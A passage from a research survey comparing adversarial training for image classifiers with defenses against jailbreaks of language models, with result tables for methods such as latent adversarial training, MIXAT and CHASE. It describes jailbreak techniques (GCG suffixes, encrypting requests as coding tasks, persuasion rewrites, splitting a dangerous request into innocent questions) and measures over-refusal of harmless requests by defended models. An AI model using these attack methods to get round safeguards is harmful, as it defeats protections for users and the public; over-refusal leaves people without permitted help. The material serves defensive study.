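| Mistral-7B | 63.3 → 9.7 | 34.5 → 11.3 | 25.9 → 22.8 | 1.2 → 4.7 |

Targeted LAT worked well against GCG and fairly well against requests in other languages. It barely helped against CodeChameleon, which encrypts a request and presents it as a programming task. The training also nearly quadrupled Llama-3's over-refusal rate. Sheshadri and colleagues had found almost no such increase on the same model, but their harmless requests may have been easier to tell from harmful ones.

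Chen and colleagues attribute the weak result on CodeChameleon to narrow perturbations. An adversary that targets one fixed harmful reply mostly makes the model comply directly, while real jailbreaks also draw out role-play, code and answers in other languages. Their own method uses no target reply. It learns many directions in an early layer, measures the average shift $c_k$ that each one causes in a deeper layer, then maximizes the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix whose columns are these shifts. The norm grows when the shifts get larger or point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 give a nuclear norm of about 1.41 if they are identical and 2 if they are at right angles.

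The learned directions produced several kinds of harmful answers, including code, without any jailbreak prompts in training. CodeChameleon's score fell to 6.3 on Qwen2.5, 8.3 on Llama-3 and 8.9 on Mistral. In a separate comparison on Qwen2.5, training on the 64 most dissimilar directions gave about the same robustness as training on all 512, which suggests variety mattered more than number. The gain was much smaller against TAP, an attack in which another language model tries many branching versions of a prompt. On Qwen2.5, TAP scored 11.6 against the new method and 12.7 against the best earlier method.

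## The view that language attacks are a different problem

The three views so far all treat the image results as evidence about language models. Some researchers doubt that the two problems are similar enough for that, but they disagree about which is harder. Some expect language models to be harder to defend than image classifiers, which would make even the poor image results too optimistic a guide. Others expect them to be easier to defend because a language model, unlike a standard classifier, can decline to answer.

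### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Rando and colleagues make the pessimistic case. They expanded their 2025 paper into Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, with the blunter subtitle "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress". They argue that problems with language models are harder to define, because "harmful" is much vaguer than "misclassified"; harder to solve, because nobody can search the space of prompts systematically; and harder to evaluate, because measuring harm and usefulness takes judgment, and companies change their models without notice. The paper applies these claims to six research areas, of which jailbreaks are the closest to unforeseen attacks on images.

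To test whether a defense stops people from getting bomb instructions, a researcher must decide what counts as a successful attack. Early studies searched the model's answer for set phrases, while most studies now use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues call this circular, since it leaves the vague part of the definition to another language model. Many of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A prompt that fools the model may also fool the judge. And if the defense filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will get a nearly perfect score while missing whatever the judge misses. Human judges don't fully solve the problem, because a non-expert can't tell whether the instructions would produce a working bomb.

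Schwinn and colleagues add that benchmarks mix different kinds of harm. Some count copying copyrighted text as a security failure, even though not all developers trained their models to avoid it. The score then reflects the developer's choices as well as the model's robustness.

The researcher also has to decide which prompts are fair attacks. With images, replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so the field settled on small changes to a given picture. Jailbreaks have no such natural limit, because a model should not give bomb instructions whatever the prompt. Some prompts still have to be ruled out, since asking a model to repeat harmful text the user just supplied reveals no new weakness. Attackers may even alter the model itself, by fine-tuning it or deleting some of its weights. This would be a trivial attack on a classifier, since anyone can fine-tune one until it is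 inaccurate. But an attacker who does it to a language model gets the harmful information, and needn't care if the model becomes worse at everything else.

Finding the worst prompt is also hard, because the attacker has to optimize a proxy for harm over discrete tokens, as Carlini also pointed out. Rando and colleagues describe the available methods as close to random search and say that the best attacks often come from human experts. They cite a 2024 study for the claim about experts, which can't establish that people still do better than automated attacks on 2026 models. Schwinn and colleagues cite other 2024 work that reached nearly 100% success by combining human-written prompts with automated optimization.

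Repeating the test later may give a different result because, as Rando and colleagues noted in 2025, developers often patch a model against a specific attack as soon as someone reports it. This protects users, but a later test may measure only the patch.

Much of this argument is about measurement, and a model that is hard to evaluate can still be robust. Searching over prompts is also hard for attackers, at least those who rely on automated methods. The argument does give reason to put less trust in a low attack success rate when the target is a language model. Rando and colleagues still draw on the image record, reasoning that if a decade of work didn't solve the small, well-defined problem of bounded pixel changes, there is little reason to expect success on a larger and vaguer one.

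### The two problems side by side

Write S(x) for the changes an attacker may make to an image x with correct label y. An attack on a classifier f succeeds if

$$\exists\, x'\in S(x):\; f(x')\neq y .$$

For a language model, write V* for all texts of any length, and let H(r) be 1 if an answer r is harmful and 0 otherwise. A jailbreak exists if

$$\exists\, p\in V^{*}:\; H(f(p))=1 .$$

The condition for images refers to an original image and its correct label, and the condition for language refers to neither.

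| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's aim | The label does not change | A harmful answer never appears |
| Attacker's options | A bounded change to a given image | Any prompt at all |
| Search | Gradient steps on pixel values | Swapping discrete tokens, or writing prompts by hand |
| Similarity | Distances that track human perception, such as LPIPS | No agreed distance between meanings |

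Adversarial training needs an original input to perturb. In the usual image test, every attacked picture is close to a natural photograph of the kind the network trained on, so the defender can train on small changes to photographs. A jailbreak doesn't have to be close to any request in the training set. A defender who trains on perturbations within a fixed distance of the hidden states of harmful requests is therefore relying on every jailbreak to fall within that distance of one of them.

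This is hard to check because there is no measure of distance between meanings. Schwinn and colleagues point out that Lp norms and edit distance, which counts changed characters, do not capture meaning. They are discussing a model's answers, but prompts have the same problem. "How do I make a bomb?" is one letter away from "How do I make a comb?", while a Finnish translation of the bomb question changes nearly every character and keeps the request. This hardly affects judging whether a jailbreak worked, because the harm is in the answer, but it leaves a defender who wants a counterpart to perceptual adversarial training without a set of "all prompts that mean the same" to train on.

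### Learning to abstain

Rando and colleagues present the case for optimism about defending language models as an objection to their own position. An image classifier must recognize guacamole and never label a cat as guacamole. A language model only has to withhold instructions for explosives in every context, and it can refuse when unsure.

Image researchers have tested how much the option to abstain helps against unseen attacks. The clearest example is confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They blame the narrowness of ordinary adversarial training on what it teaches, which is to be confident in the correct label everywhere inside the ball. There is no sensible way to extend that confidence outward, since images of other classes lie out there. Low confidence is much easier to extend. CCAT therefore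 teaches the network to become unsure as an image moves away from the original:

1. Leave half of each training batch unaltered.
2. For each image in the other half, search the L∞ ball for the change δ that makes the network most confident in a wrong label.
3. Replace the correct label with a mixture of that label and an even spread over all K classes.
4. Update the network toward these targets.

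The mixture is

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\tfrac1K,\qquad \lambda=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{10},$$

where onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct label. With ten classes and a change one tenth the size of ε, λ is about 0.35, so the target is 41% for the correct label and 6.5% for each of the others. At half of ε, λ is about 0.001 and every class gets roughly 10%.

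After training, the network rejects any image on which its highest confidence is below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would have classified correctly. The table gives error rates, in percent, among images that pass the threshold. The comparison network had ordinary adversarial training on half of each batch and could also reject images. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

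| Attack | SVHN, ordinary | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L1, 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 33.6 | 3.7 | 78.7 | 66.1 |

CCAT, trained only on L∞ changes, cut the error under L2 attacks from 99.4% to 29.0% on SVHN and roughly halved it on CIFAR-10. It also lost less clean accuracy than ordinary adversarial training. But on CIFAR-10 it did slightly worse against the training attack and hardly better against a larger version of it.

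One result suggested that these numbers overstated CCAT's robustness. Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with many restarts and kept the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the best single run against CCAT produced an error of 23.6%, and all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For the ordinary network, the two figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. If extra runs find that many new failures in CCAT, a better attack might find more.

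### What rejection costs

The usual scoring also overlooks the harm that rejections can do, because studies of abstaining classifiers had generally not penalized the rejection of any altered image. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign. Without the speed limit, the car may need a person to take over. On MNIST, with an L∞ bound of 0.4, CCAT rejected only 1.82% of clean images and had 75.5% robust accuracy when rejections counted as successes. Yet an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the test images with changes no larger than 0.02, one twentieth of the bound.

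To fix this, they penalize rejection according to the size r of the change. One version of the penalty is $(1-r/\varepsilon)^t$. With t = 1, the penalty is 1 for rejecting a clean image, the same as for misclassifying it, 0.75 for rejecting an image altered by a quarter of the bound ε, and 0 for rejecting one altered by the full bound. They also trained a classifier to take such penalties into account. On CIFAR-10, its total loss was at least 7.3% lower than that of earlier methods.

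The hopeful view is favored by the fact that a language model can respond correctly to an attack by refusing. An image classifier must still read a speed limit sign that someone has tampered with, because the driver needs to know the limit. When a language model refuses a disguised request for bomb-making instructions, nobody loses an answer they should have had. But the model may also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. In one of the tests described earlier, latent adversarial training nearly quadrupled Llama-3's refusals of these harmless requests.

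### Whether detecting an attack is easier than resisting it

A refusing model has to recognize a bad input but doesn't have to work out what the input would have been without the attack. That sounds like less work. For images it mostly isn't, as Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved. Suppose a detector, for every change up to size ε, either rejects the altered image or labels it correctly, and accepts and correctly labels the originals. Anyone can turn it into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2:

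1. Give the altered image to the detector. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of the altered one for any image the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search always finds an image, because the original is within ε/2 of the input and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so the detector's label for it is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but it requires no more training data. Tramèr argues that data limits robust classifiers more than computing power does, so a claim of very robust detection should be as surprising as a claim of very robust classification.

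He applied this to 14 published detectors, and the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art. One detector had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes of 1.45, but the best known classifier reached only 30% at that size. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Defenses with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier reached 39% for L∞ changes of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% for changes of 8/255. So the option to abstain roughly doubles the radius a defense can cover.

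The proof doesn't carry over to jailbreaks. It requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that even adversarial patches lack an obvious one. More importantly, it assumes that the original input should be answered. This is true of an altered cat picture, because the detector must accept the unaltered one. But a model should refuse a request for a bomb whether or not it is disguised, so the search in step 2 would find nothing. The theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that refusing could be easier than classifying.

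The past failures of detectors are still evidence against that hope. Rando and colleagues compare detectors of adversarial images with defenses that look for harmful directions in a language model's hidden states, and note that newer attacks defeated the image detectors. They cite work in which such language defenses did not reliably prevent harmful behavior. They also reply that an attacker can split a dangerous request into innocent questions and combine the answers, so that there is no single question the model clearly ought to refuse.

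Pretraining is another possible advantage for language models. A model trained on an enormous amount of text may already give similar hidden states to different wordings of one request, in which case a defense trained on a few wordings would cover many others. An image classifier trained on only ten labels is much less likely to group its inputs by meaning. The evidence in earlier sections is indirect and conflicting. The success of the hidden-state filter in *SoK* suggests that many disguised requests share a detectable pattern in their hidden states. But Hu and colleagues found that simple rewordings still get past adversarially trained models. Different wordings might produce similar hidden states without the model refusing all of them.

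### Image attacks without small bounds

The comparison so far sets language models beside the standard image benchmarks. Image researchers had themselves objected to those benchmarks years before. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what they are free to do:

- The attacker receives an image and may change it only in ways nobody can see.
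- The attacker receives an image and may change it freely, as long as it keeps its content.
- The attacker may submit anything that looks like a genuine input.
- The attacker may submit anything that carries a certain payload, such as an advertisement or working malware.
- The attacker may submit anything at all.

They looked for a real system whose attackers needed invisible changes and found no compelling case. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers compose an image from scratch to get past a filter, so it has no original to resemble. A jailbreak is much like spam in this respect, because the attacker may write anything that gets the harmful answer.

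Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its L∞ bound of 0.3. They changed only background pixels, so the digit stayed readable, and accuracy dropped to 0%. A randomly placed line across the image also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries. A larger bound would not have helped, because one large enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits. Gilmer and colleagues note that Goodfellow and colleagues had meant Lp perturbations as a toy problem, hoping its solution would extend to other problems. Goodfellow co-authored both papers.

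Two months later, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without any bound on the attacks. Defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get its code and weights and could submit any picture that human judges unanimously called a bird or a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) suggested that attackers use new photographs, 3D renderings, composites and generated images. One confident mistake would break the defense, but the model could abstain on any attack without losing. To keep defenders from abstaining on everything, the model had to classify at least 80% of a set of clean images correctly. A defense that survived for 90 days would win the main prize.

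These rules are close to those of jailbreaking, because the attacker can choose any input, the model can refuse, and people decide what counts. The contest could have provided a much better precedent than the Lp results, but the full version seems never to have started. Google Brain's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* project page still lists it as in preparation. A warm-up used three fixed attacks, two with small pixel changes and one with rotations and shifts, and the page reports that an entry had scored 100% on all of them by December 2019. That score is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks, since Brown and colleagues had predicted that many defenses would beat the warm-up by fitting its attacks.

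Rando and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that image researchers had studied unrestricted attacks, but said that the vast majority of the work used Lp balls. *SCOOTER* (2025) found that earlier work lacked a precise definition of unrestricted attacks, and proposed one along with a procedure for human evaluation. Jailbreaks therefore differ from the image benchmarks in letting attackers submit any input, but this is not a difference between language and images as such. Few image results exist under those conditions, which also limits what anyone can predict from them, in either direction.

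Other differences would have remained even if the contest had run. An attacker can use gradients to improve an adversarial image far more easily than to improve a prompt. People also agree on what a bird is, partly because the organizers excluded all ambiguous pictures, such as a bird riding a bicycle. Researchers could narrow the language problem in the same way. Schwinn and colleagues recommend testing one kind of harm at a time, and Rando and colleagues mention jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as a possible toy problem. Like the robust MNIST classifier, a defense that passed such a test would still need testing against everything the test left out.

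## Disputed question: does training on more kinds of attack help against the next one?

One way to broaden a defense that works mainly against the attacks used in training is to train on more kinds of attack. Learning to resist one kind could weaken the defense against another, and a model that resists every kind it was trained on could still be vulnerable to a new one. Image researchers have found examples of both problems, and language model researchers are now running similar experiments.

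### A task in which two attacks conflict

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, asked whether one model can resist several kinds of perturbation at once. They started with an artificial task that is simple enough for a proof. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 features:

$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\ldots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\qquad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}.$$

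The feature $x_0$ is strong because it usually equals the label. Each other feature is weak because it correlates only slightly with the label, but thousands of them together are very informative.

If d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η = 0.02. One possible classifier sums the weak features and predicts the sign of the total. For an example labeled +1, the total averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker allowed an L∞ change of 0.04 can subtract that amount from every weak feature. This lowers the total by 400, to an average of −200, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. An L1 change of 2 can move the total by at most 2, which barely affects accuracy.

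Another classifier uses only the strong feature. Suppose $p_0$ is 0.95. An L∞ change of 0.04 is too small to make +1 negative, but an L1 change of 2 can turn +1 into −1. The accuracies, in percent, are as follows.

| Classifier | No attack | L∞ change of 0.04 | L1 change of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the weak features | 97.7 | 2.3 | 97.6 |
| Strong feature only | 95 | 95 | 0 |

Combining the features more cleverly doesn't help. Tramèr and Boneh call two kinds of perturbation mutually exclusive if no classifier's average accuracy against the two can beat chance. They prove that L∞ perturbations of size 2η and L1 perturbations of size 2 are mutually exclusive in this task (Theorem 1).

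The proof compares two attacked examples. The first is labeled +1, and the L∞ attack shifts its weak features until they look like those of the −1 class, while its strong feature still points to +1. The second is labeled −1, and the L1 attack flips its strong feature to +1, while its weak features still point to −1. The two attacked examples come from the same distribution, so a classifier can't tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracies under these two attacks therefore add up to 100%, and a stronger attack of either kind can only lower the sum.

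A second theorem gives nearly the same result for L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts of an image. The attacker moves the strong feature to one of N positions, where it is hard to tell apart from the weak ones. If the attacker can shift the image by up to three pixels in each direction, N is 49. A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on the remaining weak features, but then it is vulnerable to L∞ changes. The average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

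The conflict depends on the attackers' budgets. If the L1 attacker could change the features by only 0.9 in total, the strong feature would keep its sign under both attacks, and the second classifier would keep its 95% accuracy against each.

### What training on several attacks costs

Tramèr and Boneh then trained real networks on several attacks at once, in two ways. Write $A_k(x)$ for the image that attack k produces from x, with n attacks in all. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attacked image gives the highest loss, while the "avg" strategy trains on all of them:

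$$\text{max:}\;\min_\theta\sum_i\max_k L\big(f(A_k(x_i)),y_i\big)\qquad\quad \text{avg:}\;\min_\theta\sum_i\frac1n\sum_k L\big(f(A_k(x_i)),y_i\big).$$

Both strategies must run every attack on every image, so the computation needed to make the training examples grows in proportion to the number of attacks. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies, in percent, for L∞ changes of 4/255 and L1 changes of 2,000/255 (about 7.8).

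| Training | Clean | L∞ | L1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Avg | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Max | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on both attacks gave the best union accuracy, but without a tradeoff between them, a single network could have matched both specialists and reached 66.2%, about five points more than the "max" network. With L∞ changes and rotations, the shortfall was also about five points on CIFAR-10 (65.7% instead of 71.0%) and nearly eight on MNIST (83.8% instead of 91.4%). Tramèr and Boneh put the usual shortfall at 5 to 10 points.

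The exception was training MNIST networks on L∞, L1 and L2 changes together. Networks trained on only one type kept at least 71.8% accuracy against that type, but the best network trained on all three classified only 52.4% of images correctly under every attack (its union accuracy), partly because of gradient masking.

The combined networks reached 100% accuracy on the attacked training images, so they had enough capacity to fit both attacks. The drop in accuracy appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suspect that the networks memorized training images because they couldn't learn features that withstand both attacks.

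The failures also overlap far more than they must. A network with 65.7% accuracy against one attack and 62.5% against another could have a union accuracy as low as 28.2% if the two attacks fooled it on different images. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) explains that union accuracy is highest when every image on which the weaker attack fools the network is also one on which the stronger attack does. The "max" network's union accuracy is 61.1%, close to the limit of 62.5%. Most images were either safe from both attacks or vulnerable to both, unlike in the artificial task, where an example safe from one attack tends to be vulnerable to the other.

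### Attacks that blend two known kinds

A network that resists two attacks separately may still fail when an attacker combines them. Tramèr and Boneh tested combinations that limit one attack to a fraction β of its usual maximum and the other to 1 − β. At β = 0.5, for instance, the attacker may rotate the image by up to 15 degrees instead of 30 and then change pixels by up to half the usual amount.

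Blending two Lp attacks does no more damage to a linear classifier than using the stronger one alone. If the two attacks at full strength lower the classifier's score by a and b, a blend with weights β and 1 − β lowers it by βa + (1 − β)b, which is never more than the larger of a and b. The CIFAR-10 network behaved roughly this way, since its accuracy fell only from 61.1% under the worse of the L∞ and L1 attacks to 58.0% under the blend.

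Blending pixel changes with rotations reduced accuracy much more, from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. The MNIST network had trained on both attacks at full strength, but still lost 21 percentage points to a mixture of weaker versions. Such a mixture is a mild kind of unforeseen attack, and a real attacker would be likely to try it.

### Joint training on ImageNet

Kang and colleagues used the "max" strategy for joint training in their ImageNet-UA experiments. Adding L∞ attacks to L2 training barely raised the mUAR, from 50.7 to 50.9. Geometry again explains much of this. The joint network with the best score trained on L2 changes of up to 4,800, which already include every L∞ change of up to about 12, so adding L∞ changes of up to 16 gave it little that was new.

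L∞ and warping attacks overlap much less, and the results of combining them were erratic. A network trained on both L∞ changes of up to 4 and warps of up to 2 scored 68 against L∞ and 63 against warping. Networks trained on only one of the attacks scored 72 and 68 against their own attack, so joint training led to the usual drop of about five points. With both sizes doubled, the joint network scored 65 against warping, while a network trained on the same warps alone scored 81. Adding the L∞ examples didn't help against L∞ either, where the two networks scored 35 and 36.

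Adding L∞ attacks to L1 training lowered the scores against both. With L1 changes of up to 153,000, the score fell from 81 to 72 against L1 and from 54 to 51 against L∞. Difficulty in optimizing the joint objective seems a more likely cause than a conflict between the attacks, which can't easily explain why adding L∞ examples made a network worse against L∞.

### Later methods for several norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, blamed part of the cost on the training attack. The "max" strategy runs each attack separately from start to finish and compares only the results. Their method, multi steepest descent, compares the attacks at every step:

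1. From the current perturbation, take one step of the L∞ attack, one of the L2 attack and one of the L1 attack.
2. Project each result into its own ball.
3. Keep the one with the highest loss and continue from there.

On CIFAR-10, with bounds of 0.03 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, they reported a union accuracy of 47.0%, compared with 40.6% for the simpler strategies. On MNIST the gain was larger, from 42.1% to 58.4%.

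The CIFAR-10 advantage disappeared in a comparison in *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024), which used AutoAttack at nearly the same bounds. Multi steepest descent reached 43.9% union accuracy, and plain "max" reached 44.0%. Jiang and Singh's own method adds a penalty that keeps the network's predictions under two attacks similar, and mixes in useful parts of ordinary training. It reached 44.6%, although results varied by about 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs. Larger networks with extra data raised the union accuracy to 53.3%. *S2O* (2026) reports a further improvement when Jiang and Singh's method also includes a penalty based on the statistics of the network's weights.

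These scores all measure resistance to attacks used in training. Jiang and Singh also tested whether training on more attacks helps against new ones, using six types of attack that none of the networks had trained on. The table shows results for four of these, the mean over all six, and union accuracy, all as percentages on CIFAR-10. L0 attacks change a limited number of pixels by any amount.

| Training | L0 | Fog | Snow | JPEG | Mean of six | All six |
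|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 only | 79.0 | 41.4 | 22.9 | 48.4 | 46.9 | 12.8 |
| L2 only | 67.5 | 48.7 | 26.1 | 45.4 | 47.5 | 16.2 |
| L∞ only | 55.5 | 44.7 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 46.2 | 19.1 |
| Max | 56.2 | 42.9 | 35.4 | 55.7 | 49.6 | 24.4 |
| Jiang and Singh | 55.5 | 40.5 | 40.2 | 56.1 | 50.9 | 26.1 |

The most direct image evidence shows that training on more kinds of attack helps modestly. Training on several norms raised union accuracy by five to seven points over the best single-norm network, but raised mean accuracy by only two to three. Most of the gain was against JPEG and snow. Both multi-norm networks did worse than the L2-only network against fog, and scored more than 20 points below the L1-only network against L0 attacks.

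A classifier can also become robust to more attacks without being trained on more of them. On CIFAR-10, perceptual adversarial training did about as well as training on four attacks, without using any of the four.

### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 concerns one distribution, which Tramèr and Boneh point out is much simpler than real data. They add that such results do not necessarily mean adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest instead that current networks learn superficial patterns that resemble the weak and strong features of their task.

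Their own experiments support this caution. The theorem predicts accuracy no better than chance, while the CIFAR-10 networks lost about five points. In the artificial task, the two attacks together can erase everything that distinguishes the classes. But a person can still easily recognize a truck in a photograph with slight noise or a slight tilt, and a network that used the same evidence would not have to trade robustness to one attack for robustness to the other.

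The theorem transfers even less well to jailbreaks. Its proof requires two classes that attackers can push in opposite directions, so that the right answer for one example is wrong for the other. But a request for bomb instructions should be refused whether it is disguised as a story or followed by a string of gibberish. A model that refused everything would resist every jailbreak, so two jailbreaks cannot be mutually exclusive in Tramèr and Boneh's sense.

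A language model could still confuse harmful and harmless requests in a similar way. A novelist's question about a poisoning scene may look just like an attacker's question presented as fiction. If the model can't tell them apart, it has to answer both or refuse both. This kind of trade-off would show up as over-refusal, although the model might also have trouble learning several defenses at once, as Kang and colleagues' networks did.

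### Rephrased prompts and continuous attacks together

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MIXAT*, combined two kinds of training attack that have opposite weaknesses. Continuous attacks on the embeddings are cheap, but they stay close to the original request. Rephrased prompts can move far away from it, but each is only a single point. The method therefore does both:

1. Rewrite a harmful request with PAP, an attack that uses one of 40 persuasion strategies, such as an appeal to authority.
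2. Run the continuous attack of Xhonneux and colleagues around the embeddings of the rewritten request.
3. Train the model to refuse the result, and on ordinary text to keep it useful.

Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use the originals, with the continuous attack applied to both. For comparison, Dékány and colleagues trained models on each kind of attack alone, and on the two kinds in alternation without combining them.

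They tested Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the attacks. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one of seven tests, including the plain request, succeeded. The last column gives the share of requests answered in XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous.

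| Model and training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human-written | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, none | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Zephyr, continuous only | 25.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Zephyr, rephrased only | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Zephyr, alternating | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| Zephyr, combined | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
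| Llama-3, none | 45.0 | 67.5 | 47.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3, continuous only | 30.0 | 70.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3, rephrased only | 2.5 | 22.5 | 52.5 | 40.0 | 70.0 | 84.4 |
| Llama-3, alternating | 10.0 | 25.0 | 20.0 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3, combined | 0.0 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 |

The language models trained on one kind of attack look much like the image classifiers trained on a single norm. On Zephyr, training on rephrased prompts nearly stopped PAP but left GCG with a 55% success rate, and continuous training did the reverse. The combined model resisted both. On Llama-3, adding the rephrased prompts might have weakened the defense against GCG, which succeeded on 9 of the 40 requests instead of 3. But the other three models showed no such increase, and a difference of six requests is small.

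Combining the attacks also worked better than alternating between them, which fits the image result on blended attacks. Alternating trains the model on both sets of attacks, while combining also trains it on mixtures of the two. On the Qwen models, the "any attack" rate fell from 92.5% and 82.5% with continuous training alone to 15.0% and 7.5% with the combined method.

PAIR succeeded on none of the 40 requests against the combined Zephyr model and on one against the combined Llama-3 model, though neither model had trained on it. But PAIR resembles PAP in that it also rewrites the request. GCG, which appends optimized tokens, is a better test of robustness to a new kind of attack, and it remained the most successful attack against three of the four combined models. When Dékány and colleagues made GCG prompts a tenth of the training mix, GCG's success rate fell to 2.5% on the three models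 they tried. Adding GCG increased Zephyr's training time from about two hours to 16.

Varying the attacks helped, and so did generating new ones during training. Generating them all in advance, against the original model, raised the "any attack" rate on Llama-3 from 25.0% to 52.5%.

The combined models refused many harmless requests, 26% on Zephyr and between 53% and 60% on the other three models. On every model, they refused more than the version trained on rephrased prompts alone. They refused fewer than the version trained on the continuous attack alone on Zephyr and the larger Qwen model, but more on Llama-3 and the smaller Qwen model. Adding GCG prompts increased refusals on Zephyr and reduced them on Llama-3 and the smaller Qwen model. So over-refusal did not rise steadily with the number of attack types, and much of it seems to come with training on the continuous attack.

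### New jailbreaks as combinations of old ones

If later attacks mostly reuse the tricks of earlier ones, a defender could prepare for them without knowing their exact form. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) propose that new jailbreaks largely recombine "adversarial skills" from older attacks. They used an automated pipeline to extract these skills from 32 attack papers published over two years and compress them into a dictionary of basic skills. Language models then wrote a readable description of each basic skill.

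Dabas and colleagues found that unseen attacks could be explained as combinations of a few skills from earlier attacks, and that the explanations improved as the dictionary of skills grew. The improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a larger dictionary gives more ways to fit any attack and should rarely fit worse. Skills as broad as "adopt a persona" could also describe almost any prompt without helping a defender stop it.

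The training result is a better test of the idea. Dabas and colleagues' method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training, trains a model on varied combinations of skills rather than on separate attacks. The number of combinations grows quickly, so a dictionary of 50 skills would contain 1,225 pairs and 19,600 sets of three, far more than any collection of published jailbreaks covers. They report substantially better robustness to unseen attacks, including jailbreaks spread over several turns of conversation, with low over-refusal. The improvement depended on covering more skills, and adding more data alone was not enough.

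This agrees with the results for combined attacks in *MIXAT* and for blended image attacks, where training on the component attacks separately did not fully protect the model. The approach would not help against a jailbreak that uses a skill absent from the dictionary. New attacks may also look more derivative in two years of published work than they will later, because researchers build on each other's work and an attacker with an original method has reasons not to publish it.

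### Changing only the training attacks

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) varied only the source of the attacks used in training. They trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests without giving it any examples of jailbreaks, and rewarded it only when the target model complied and the answer still served the original request. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse the successful rewrites. For comparison, they trained a second copy the same way on prompts produced by PAIR.

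Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing its harmful content was, with refusals scoring 0. Across PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN, PAP and translation into rarely used languages, the model trained on the discovered rewrites had an average score 43.2% lower than the original model's. The PAIR-trained model's average was only 28.6% lower. It did well against PAIR but much worse against the unrelated attacks, the same pattern seen in image classifiers.

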